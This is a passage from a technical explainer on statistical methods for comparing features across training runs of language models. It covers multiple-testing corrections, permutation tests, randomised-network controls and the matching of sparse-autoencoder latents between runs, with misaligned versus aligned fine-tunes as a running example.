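A study that corrects perfectly for lineage can still report false associations because it tests many features. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these errors, but with few runs it can set a threshold that no feature could reach. Other procedures are less strict because they limit a different kind of error.

### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

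The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false association across all the tests. With m tests, the Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α, such as 0.05, by setting the threshold for each test at α/m.

Each unrelated feature passes with probability at most α/m, so the probability that at least one of m such features passes is at most m × α/m = α. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018) note in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate and their application* that this guarantee holds however the tests are correlated.

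The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. It equals the family-wise error rate when no feature has a real association and is smaller otherwise. Their procedure keeps it at or below a level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
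2. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and report the k features with the smallest p-values.

If a researcher tests m features and reports the k features with p-values up to a limit t, chance alone will contribute at most about m × t of them. Setting t = k × q/m therefore keeps the number of false findings to at most about k × q, which is a share q of the features reported.

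Suppose a study tests ten features at the 5% level, and the five smallest p-values are as follows:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Two features are significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. The third feature's p-value is above its limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still includes that feature because the fourth feature's p-value is within its own limit.

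The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, and nobody has shown that the p-values for SAE latents meet this condition. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests, which leaves one finding in the table, and about 15 for two million.

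Controlling the false discovery rate is best suited to scans that produce candidates for stricter follow-up experiments, as *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends for genetics and brain imaging. For a short list of tests, Brinster and colleagues prefer to control the family-wise error rate. They tested 57 SNPs from a scan of kidney function in a second set of studies, and 56 had effects in the same direction as before. Storey's q-value method gains power by estimating how many of the tested features are truly unrelated to the outcome, but this estimate is unreliable with few tests. The method classified all 57 SNPs as significant, including the one whose effect had reversed.

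### Nine misaligned models against nine aligned ones

Suppose a researcher compares nine misaligned models, which tend to give harmful answers, with nine aligned ones on 2.1 million SAE latents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE of this size, but it tested its candidate latents by experiment and did not rely on p-values.

A latent separates the groups perfectly if all nine misaligned models have higher values than all nine aligned ones, or all have lower values. There are 48,620 ways to choose which nine of the 18 models are labelled "misaligned". If a latent has nothing to do with misalignment and the models are unrelated, each choice is equally likely, and two of them give perfect separation, so the probability is 2/48,620, or about 0.00004. Among 2.1 million such latents, about 86 will separate the groups perfectly by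 chance. If the latents were independent, the number would usually fall between 68 and 105.

In an exact permutation test, the researcher measures the difference between the groups, repeats the measurement for every possible assignment of the labels, and takes as the p-value the share of assignments with a difference at least as large. With nine models in each group, there are 48,620 possible assignments. The real assignment and its mirror image always count, so no latent can have a p-value below 2/48,620. With a Bonferroni correction at 0.05, a latent can therefore pass only if the researcher runs at most 1,215 tests. For 2.1 million tests, the researcher would need at least 15 models in each group for any latent to pass.

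With nine runs in each group, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can succeed only if many latents separate the groups. At the 5% level, it reports the perfectly separating latents once there are 1,728 of them, because the 86 or so expected by chance are 5% of that number. The researcher would still not know which latents were the false positives. Benjamini-Yekutieli would require about 26,000 perfectly separating latents.

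Many of the 2.1 million latents may never be active on the chosen prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7–27% of latents in its four models changed their activation at all after fine-tuning. If the same share applied here, between 147,000 and 567,000 latents would be worth testing, and chance would produce between 6 and 23 perfect separations. The researcher has to exclude inactive latents without looking at the labels, because choosing latents that differ between the groups would bias the test.

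A permutation test can also get around the limit of 1,215 by using the size of the difference. For every assignment of the labels, the researcher computes a t statistic for each latent and records only the largest. A latent passes if its real t statistic is larger than the recorded maximum in at least 95% of assignments. Dudbridge and Gusnanto did the same with the smallest p-value, as did *Selection in action*, a genome scan of Belgian Blue cattle. Nine models per group are then enough if a latent separates the groups by a much wider margin than noise produces. But a latent that is zero in every aligned model and almost constant in the misaligned ones will have a huge t statistic even if the difference is tiny, and a few such latents can dominate the maximum.

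With more runs, researchers can't try every assignment, so they draw some at random. If no random draw gives a difference at least as extreme as the real one, some software reports a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against this. Counting the real assignment as one of the draws avoids the problem. If b of the B random draws are at least as extreme as the real result, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Testing 2.1 million latents separately with Bonferroni would then take about 42 million draws, whereas a few thousand are enough for the largest-statistic method.

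### Which labels may be shuffled

A permutation test is valid only if, when the feature has no effect, the shuffled data are as likely as the real data. Related models violate this condition. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) dealt with the same problem in brain scans of siblings by using only shuffles that preserve the family structure.

In the example of the 80 fine-tunes of base models A and B, the feature was more common among A's fine-tunes, which also misbehaved more. Shuffling the misbehaviour among all 80 gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the spurious difference of 30 percentage points between fine-tunes with and without the feature. Shuffling only within each lineage keeps the misbehaviour rate at 80% for A's fine-tunes and 20% for B's. The average difference across these shuffles is also 30 points, so the observed difference is no evidence that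 the feature has an effect.

Restricted shuffling leaves fewer possible assignments. The table shows the consequences for 18 models under three designs. The last column gives the number of noise latents, out of 2.1 million, that could reach the smallest p-value by chance.

| Design | Allowed assignments | Smallest p-value | Tests Bonferroni allows | Noise latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 unrelated models | 48,620 | 0.00004 | 1,215 | 86 |
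| Nine pairs, one misaligned and one aligned model in each | 512 | 0.004 | 12 | 8,203 |
| Six lineages of three models, all three with the same label | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 210,000 |

When each misaligned fine-tune has an aligned counterpart trained on the same topic, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, labels can be swapped only within a pair, which gives 2⁹ = 512 assignments for nine pairs. Ignoring the pairs usually makes the test too strict, because each topic contributes equally to both groups. Ignoring the lineages in the last row makes it too lenient. A latent that is constant within each lineage has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly, but when it does, the unrestricted test gives a p-value of 0.00004.

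### Correlated features and their stand-ins

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, since two nearly identical features amount to one test. Geneticists therefore estimate an *effective number* of tests. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* (Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues, 2008) counted one test for each block of linked SNPs and one for each SNP outside the blocks. By this count, the 500,000 SNPs on a commercial panel amounted to 67,000 tests, and 2.4 million SNPs from people of European descent in Utah amounted to 164,000. For one type of variant, correcting for 164,000 tests instead of 2.4 million reduced the number of patients needed from 6,160 to 5,270.

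The result depends heavily on how one defines a block. On chromosome 1, three definitions gave 12,555, 28,051 and 48,152 tests. The total of 164,000 is far below the 693,000 that Dudbridge and Gusnanto obtained by shuffling labels. Shuffling is more reliable because it measures the false-positive rate directly. It also works for SAE latents, which have no chromosome to divide into blocks.

Metabolomics researchers, who study small molecules in the body, sometimes estimate the number of independent tests from the principal components of their data. This shortcut also fails badly with few runs, because a table of 18 runs has at most 17 components, however many latents it contains. Dividing 0.05 by 17 gives a threshold of 0.003, which about 6,200 of 2.1 million noise latents would pass.

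Correlation between features also makes it hard to tell which one matters. Suppose a causal feature has a correlation R with the behaviour, and a stand-in feature is linked to the behaviour only through its correlation r with the causal one. The stand-in then has a correlation of r × R with the behaviour. With r = 0.9 and R = 0.7, that is 0.63. In a sample of 18 runs, the stand-in will show a stronger correlation than the causal feature nearly one time in five. With 20 such stand-ins, the causal feature would rarely show the strongest correlation.

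An SAE latent can stand in for a causal latent that it overlaps with, much as a genetic variant can stand in for a causal neighbour through linkage disequilibrium. Wang and colleagues found several latents related to sarcasm whose directions were much more similar than those of random latents, though not identical. An SAE may also split one concept into several narrower latents. If a causal feature is the sum of four equal and independent parts, each part correlates with the behaviour only half as strongly as the whole, so a scan could miss all four.

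Stand-ins also complicate the false discovery rate, because the procedure counts latents rather than separate discoveries. Suppose a scan at the 5% level reports 60 latents, of which 57 overlap with one real feature and three are unrelated false positives. Then 5% of the reported latents are false, but so are three of the four separate findings. Geneticists avoid this by grouping linked SNPs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value in each group, which is how Brinster and colleagues arrived at their 57 SNPs. Researchers would have to group latents by their correlations or by the similarity of their directions.

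### Controls with randomised networks

Even when a strict threshold rules out chance, an association may have nothing to do with what a model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, without a correction for multiple comparisons, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

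The researchers repeated the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether each layer's principal components correlated with the review being positive. Some passed the 0.05 threshold, though the researchers do not expect them to survive a correction for multiple tests. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted the sentiment with some success. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the probe's result, because the words carry information about sentiment and some of it survives random layers.

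To detect such cases, the paper proposes a test against randomised networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits, for example the accuracy of the probe.
2. Randomise the weights of the same architecture and apply the same method, B times.
3. Compute the p-value as (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one.

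Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048. In a comparison with 100 randomised networks, probes for sentiment did better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the randomised ones only in the middle layers. The paper also tested how well a linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of named places in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word embeddings, which are the model's input vectors, explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The final layers were clearly above the random baseline, so the model had learned some geography beyond what was in its embeddings.

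SAE latents need the same control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on random networks often scored about as well on standard measures as SAEs trained on real models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) used a real network but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. A latent may therefore be interpretable even if the model doesn't use it.

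Randomised networks can show whether a feature depends on training, but they cannot replace the permutation test in a cross-run study. They all produce meaningless text, so they do not vary in refusal or misalignment, and the feature has no differences to predict. The permutation test instead shuffles the behaviour values among trained runs, with the shuffles restricted to account for shared lineage.

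### What the Dead Salmons paper asks researchers to report

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. *Estimation error* covers variation between seeds or datasets and failure to correct for multiple tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between measurement and claim. For example, a researcher might find that a concept can be read from the activations and conclude that the model computes it. The BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and this mismatch.

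The paper considers non-identifiability the most serious problem and gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Explanations that use only the first node, only the second, or both all predict every output correctly. Testing more inputs would not show which explanation is right, but forcing one node to 1 while the input is 0 would. The feature found in every fine-tune of A and none of B has the same problem.

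Its recommendations for reporting are:

1. State the behaviour, the inputs, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains with the best explanation.
3. Check whether the evidence supports only one explanation, and if not, report all those that fit.
4. Give the uncertainty, for instance from different seeds, datasets, checkpoints and analysis choices.
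5. Compare the result with randomised controls.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

The paper responds to five other positions. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but the paper points out that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies. Realists hold that a network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which does not help with the two nodes because they are equally simple. A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims, but many claims in interpretability are about what a component does. Pragmatists judge explanations by their usefulness, and the paper objects that a benchmark without a control can mislead them too. It exempts exploratory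 work that only generates hypotheses. A scan over millions of latents could qualify if researchers present the results as candidates.

### Knockoffs

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as future work. At least one paper, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), has tried such a method on SAE latents. It used *knockoffs*, which control the false discovery rate and account for correlated features.

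A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the outcome, so it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. The researcher fits one regression with all the originals and all the copies, and computes for each feature

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

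An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the features with W ≥ t. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least ten findings, or the method reports none. A stand-in usually fails the test if the causal feature is also in the regression, since it adds nothing to the prediction. If the causal feature is missing, the stand-in can still pass.

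Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The outcome was whether a sentence was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents with the highest average activation, because the method needs more samples than features to estimate the correlations. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 latents. The threshold was 0.158, so at most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

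The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are often exactly zero, and one of the highest-ranked latents was active on only about 5% of inputs. The study also used a single random set of copies, and another set could have led to a somewhat different selection. A latent can fail the test because the test lacks power or because an overlapping latent took its place in the regression, so the results do not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the tested latents carry no relevant signal.

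The main limitation for cross-run research is that the samples are texts processed by one model. The 10% target applies only to associations between latents and sentiment in other sentences processed by the same Pythia-70M, so it gives no information about another training run. If the samples were 18 runs, the same procedure could handle at most 17 latents, because it requires more samples than features.

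### Choices that the correction does not count

The number of tests is often larger than the number of features, because a researcher also has to choose a layer, a set of prompts, a judge that decides which answers are harmful, and a threshold for calling a model misaligned. Four layers, three sets of prompts, two judges and two thresholds give 48 possible analyses. If these were independent and a given feature had no relation to misalignment, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 for that feature would be 91%. Real analyses of the same runs overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

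In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) faced 48 analyses in a study of oxygen levels during brain surgery. They propose treating these like 48 features and comparing the smallest real p-value with the smallest p-value from each shuffle of the data. They illustrate this with a study that examined many foods and linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one food gave a p-value that small in about 28% of shuffles. A cross-run study can use the same method if it repeats the whole analysis, including every layer and judge, for each shuffle.

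This only works if researchers keep track of what they tried. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, discloses that its sample of latents was not the first design tried. An earlier comparison of stable and unstable latents had found no difference, and a broader sample had shown a correlation that existed partly by construction. Readers can then take the earlier attempts into account, though there is no formula for doing so.

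Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) compared groups of ten trained networks with different wiring, using each network as one observation. It applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 39 tests and found 25 significant differences. Correcting separately within six families of tests, one for each scientific question, gave the same 25. The study had defined these families before the pooled analysis.

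### Selecting and estimating on the same runs

Using the same runs to select the best latent and to measure how well it predicts the behaviour is *circular*, because the researcher chose the latent for predicting well in those runs. Each of the 86 noise latents in the example classifies all 18 models correctly, but would do no better than chance on new ones. Cross-validation does not fix this if the researcher used all 18 models to choose the latent.

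One remedy is to set some runs aside. The researcher could choose a latent using five misaligned and four aligned models, then test it on the other nine. If only one latent is tested and it is noise, it has a 1/126 (0.008) chance of separating those nine perfectly in the predicted direction, and this probability needs no correction for the 2.1 million latents in the original scan. But if the researcher tests every latent that separated the first nine models, about 33,000 of them will be noise, and about 265 of those will pass the second test. Models from the same lineage also have to stay in the same group, or the second test will partly repeat the first.

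Splitting the prompts is easier but protects against a different problem. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others, in four pairs of a model and an SAE. The split guards against latents that suit only the first set of prompts, but not against those peculiar to one training run. Even with separate prompts, associations poorly predicted the latents' effects. Guo and colleagues switched off latents one at a time and compared the change in the model's output with a prediction based on association. The prediction had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for a prediction from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations.

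Selection also exaggerates real effects. Among features with similar true effects, those that pass a threshold tend to be the ones whose estimates were inflated by chance, which is known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose a feature truly raises misbehaviour by 5 percentage points and the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. At the 0.05 level, a positive estimate must be at least 9.8 points to be significant, which is 1.96 times the true effect. The table gives the average for this case and for a study with 25 times as many independent runs, which reduces the standard error to 1 point.

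| Standard error | Number of tests (Bonferroni) | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of detection | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 9.8 | 17% | 12.5 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 20.3 | 0.1% | 21.7 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 4.1 | 83% | 5.3 |

In the small study, correcting for 1,000 tests reduces the number of false findings but raises the average overestimate of a real effect from 2.5 times to more than four times. In the large study there is hardly any exaggeration. A researcher who plans a follow-up based on the 21.7 points would use far too few runs, and might then take the failure to confirm the effect as proof that it never existed. Estimating the effect in new runs that were not used in the selection removes this bias.

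## Deciding whether two runs have the same feature

The tests described so far assume that a column holds the same quantity in every row. For a refusal rate, researchers can ensure this by giving every model the same prompts. For an internal feature, they have to decide which part of one network corresponds to which part of another, and a wrong match can hide a real association or create a false one.

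### Matching latents by direction

Each SAE latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually compare two latents by the *cosine similarity* of these vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here is an invented example with two latents from each of two SAEs:

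| | Latent X | Latent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Features A and B in one run are both most similar to feature X in the other. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total similarity of 1.20. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which here is A with Y and B with X, at 1.65.

The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even when no good one exists, so researchers also need a threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Chance alone would rarely produce such a match, because in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 32,768 random directions would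 typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the SAE's initial weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

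Latents with similar directions can do different things. Li tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). Li removed one latent's contribution from the model, separately removed the contribution of its Hungarian match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

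Li could predict nearly all these results from the layer where the latents act. At that layer, the error is

error = 1 + r² − 2 × r × c × ρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two latents' activations over the same inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r gives an error of 1 − (c × ρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires c × ρ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, however closely the activations agree. The usual threshold is therefore too low to show that two latents are interchangeable.

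Cosine similarity also requires common axes. Two SAEs trained on the same model share axes, and fine-tunes of one base model roughly do, because they start from the same weights. Separate pretraining runs do not, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that models of different widths need not even share a space, so researchers have to compare them through their responses to the same inputs. For latents, this means giving both models the same texts and matching latents whose activations rise and fall together.

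### How much of the disagreement comes from the tool

In each comparison by Paulo and Belrose, both SAEs were trained on the same model, so all the disagreement came from the SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this instability for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching latent, meaning one whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none.

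The table compares three types of SAE from the study. A latent is "stable" if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and "unstable" if it reappeared in at most 5%. ReLU is the standard version, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
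| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less well. More training helped, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee stability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found that SAEs trained on small samples often reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million tokens. But for one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million.

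Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents vary individually but span similar subspaces in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. They reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. A cross-run study could therefore use activation strength within such a subspace as its column, since this would not depend on the directions each SAE learned.

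Another solution is a much smaller dictionary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with only 15 latents on the average activation of each sentence in a model's reasoning. Over five seeds, an average of 93.3% of latents matched, or 14 of 15. Having fewer columns also makes the correction for multiple tests less strict. With 15 columns, a latent that perfectly separates two groups of models can pass the Bonferroni correction in a permutation test with six models per group, whereas 2.1 million columns would require 15 per group. But 15 latents can represent only broad categories, such as checking an intermediate result, and would miss a narrow feature that affects one kind of refusal.

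A researcher comparing two models needs at least two SAE seeds per model. The match rate between SAEs of the same model is the baseline, and only a lower rate between models suggests that the models differ. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) made both comparisons to study pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. SAEs with different seeds on the same model matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents, but SAEs of the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that their pruning results are not artefacts of SAE training.

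A pruned model cannot resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so something else must have raised the match rate. The likely cause is that the SAEs compared between models shared a seed, so they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed also explains another group's success in matching latents across layers, because they learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for its whole Gemma Scope collection of SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to shared initial weights.

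Training several SAEs per model with different seeds also helps when a latent seems to be missing, since the model may lack the feature or the SAE may have failed to learn it. If SAEs normally find the feature half the time when it is present, five independent SAEs would all miss it about 3% of the time. If they normally find it 95% of the time, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. Researchers should not drop features just because some models lack them, since a feature that only misaligned models have may be the one they are looking for.

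### Shared dictionaries and crosscoders

Researchers can avoid matching features across runs by training one SAE and applying it to every model. Each latent is then computed the same way in every run. This suits fine-tunes of one base model, but the SAE may have no latent for a feature that exists only in models it was not trained on.

A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on several models together. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied the version for a base model and its chat fine-tune:

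base activation ≈ Σ over latents f × d(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ over latents f × d(chat)

The crosscoder computes each latent's strength f from both models' activations, so f is the same for both. Only the decoder vectors d differ between the models, so any model-specific measure of the latent has to come from them, for instance from their lengths. If d(base) has length zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

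Minder and colleagues found two ways a latent can wrongly appear specific to the chat model. The standard training penalty is f times the sum of the lengths of d(base) and d(chat), which can shrink d(base) to zero even though the base model has a weak version of the concept. The crosscoder can also represent the base model's version by a combination of other latents. To detect both errors, they scaled each chat direction to fit the base model's activations as well as possible, then did the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base scale to the chat scale is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the apparently chat-only latents from the standard crosscoder showed one of the errors. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest latents, without a penalty on length, largely avoided both errors.

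Training can also be biased in the opposite direction, toward shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers and reserved some latents for each model. In simulated data with known concepts, reserving latents found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a latent reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. The number of reserved latents does not measure how much two models differ, because the researchers choose it in advance.

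Each of these crosscoders covered two models. A crosscoder for 30 runs would need 30 decoders, and adding another run later would require more training, which could change the existing decoder columns.

### Features defined by what they do

A functional definition needs neither a dictionary nor matched directions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using the score

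score = average over positions i of the attention from token i to token i − 1

The highest score among a model's heads gives one number per run, wherever that head is. Trott distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- **Functional:** they meet the same definition of what they do.
- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer or at the same relative depth.
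- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways. For example, an induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence, works together with a previous-token head.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested the position and timing of previous-token heads on nine seeds each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, measuring each one at 16 checkpoints on the text of ten short stories. In all four sizes, previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The curves of the highest previous-token score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the attention emerged slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Position was much less consistent. In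 the smallest model, the heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and there was little agreement between sizes.

The correlations overstate how closely the timing agrees, because any two curves that rise from near zero to a plateau correlate strongly. The checkpoints around the time the heads emerged were also about a factor of two apart in training steps, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to see. The results for position depended partly on the definition, since they changed when Trott divided the score by the head's attention to the current token. Even so, a column defined as "head 5 in layer 3" would clearly contain different things in different runs.

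Trott answers five objections. The first is that interpretability only aims to describe individual models. Trott replies that many researchers hope to find universal mechanisms. The second is that automated tools will make generalisation unnecessary, because they can examine each new model directly. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of the results. The third is that previous-token heads are too simple and the Pythia models too alike. Trott replies that a theory of generalisation should work at least in this easy case. The fourth is that a shared function is enough to call two mechanisms the same. Trott agrees that it is the minimum requirement, but says that agreement in timing or position would strengthen the case. The fifth is that most developers do not release several seeds or checkpoints. Trott accepts that this makes the question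 harder to study, though no less important, and points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as models researchers can use now.

The study measured what the heads attend to but didn't test whether they affect the model's predictions. The main measure in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, and it covers all attention heads without naming a function for each. The researchers trained 26 designs of small language models, using 50 seeds for each two-, four- or eight-layer design and five for each 12-layer design. They gave every model the same prompts and compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. They defined a head's stability as its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of another run, averaged over runs.

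In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered stability. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable but barely changed how well those models predicted text.

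A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated heads. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a positive cosine similarity, and choosing the best match from eight or more heads raises it further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Early and late heads are therefore more likely to have a close match in another run, so part of the drop in stability in the middle layers may reflect variety within those layers rather than instability between runs.

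### Similar representations with different features

Bali and colleagues found that the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more consistent between runs than the attention heads. This fits the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a broader claim by Huh and co-workers (2024) that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world, even with different architectures or training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that Huh and co-workers found only a very weak trend with one standard measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another.

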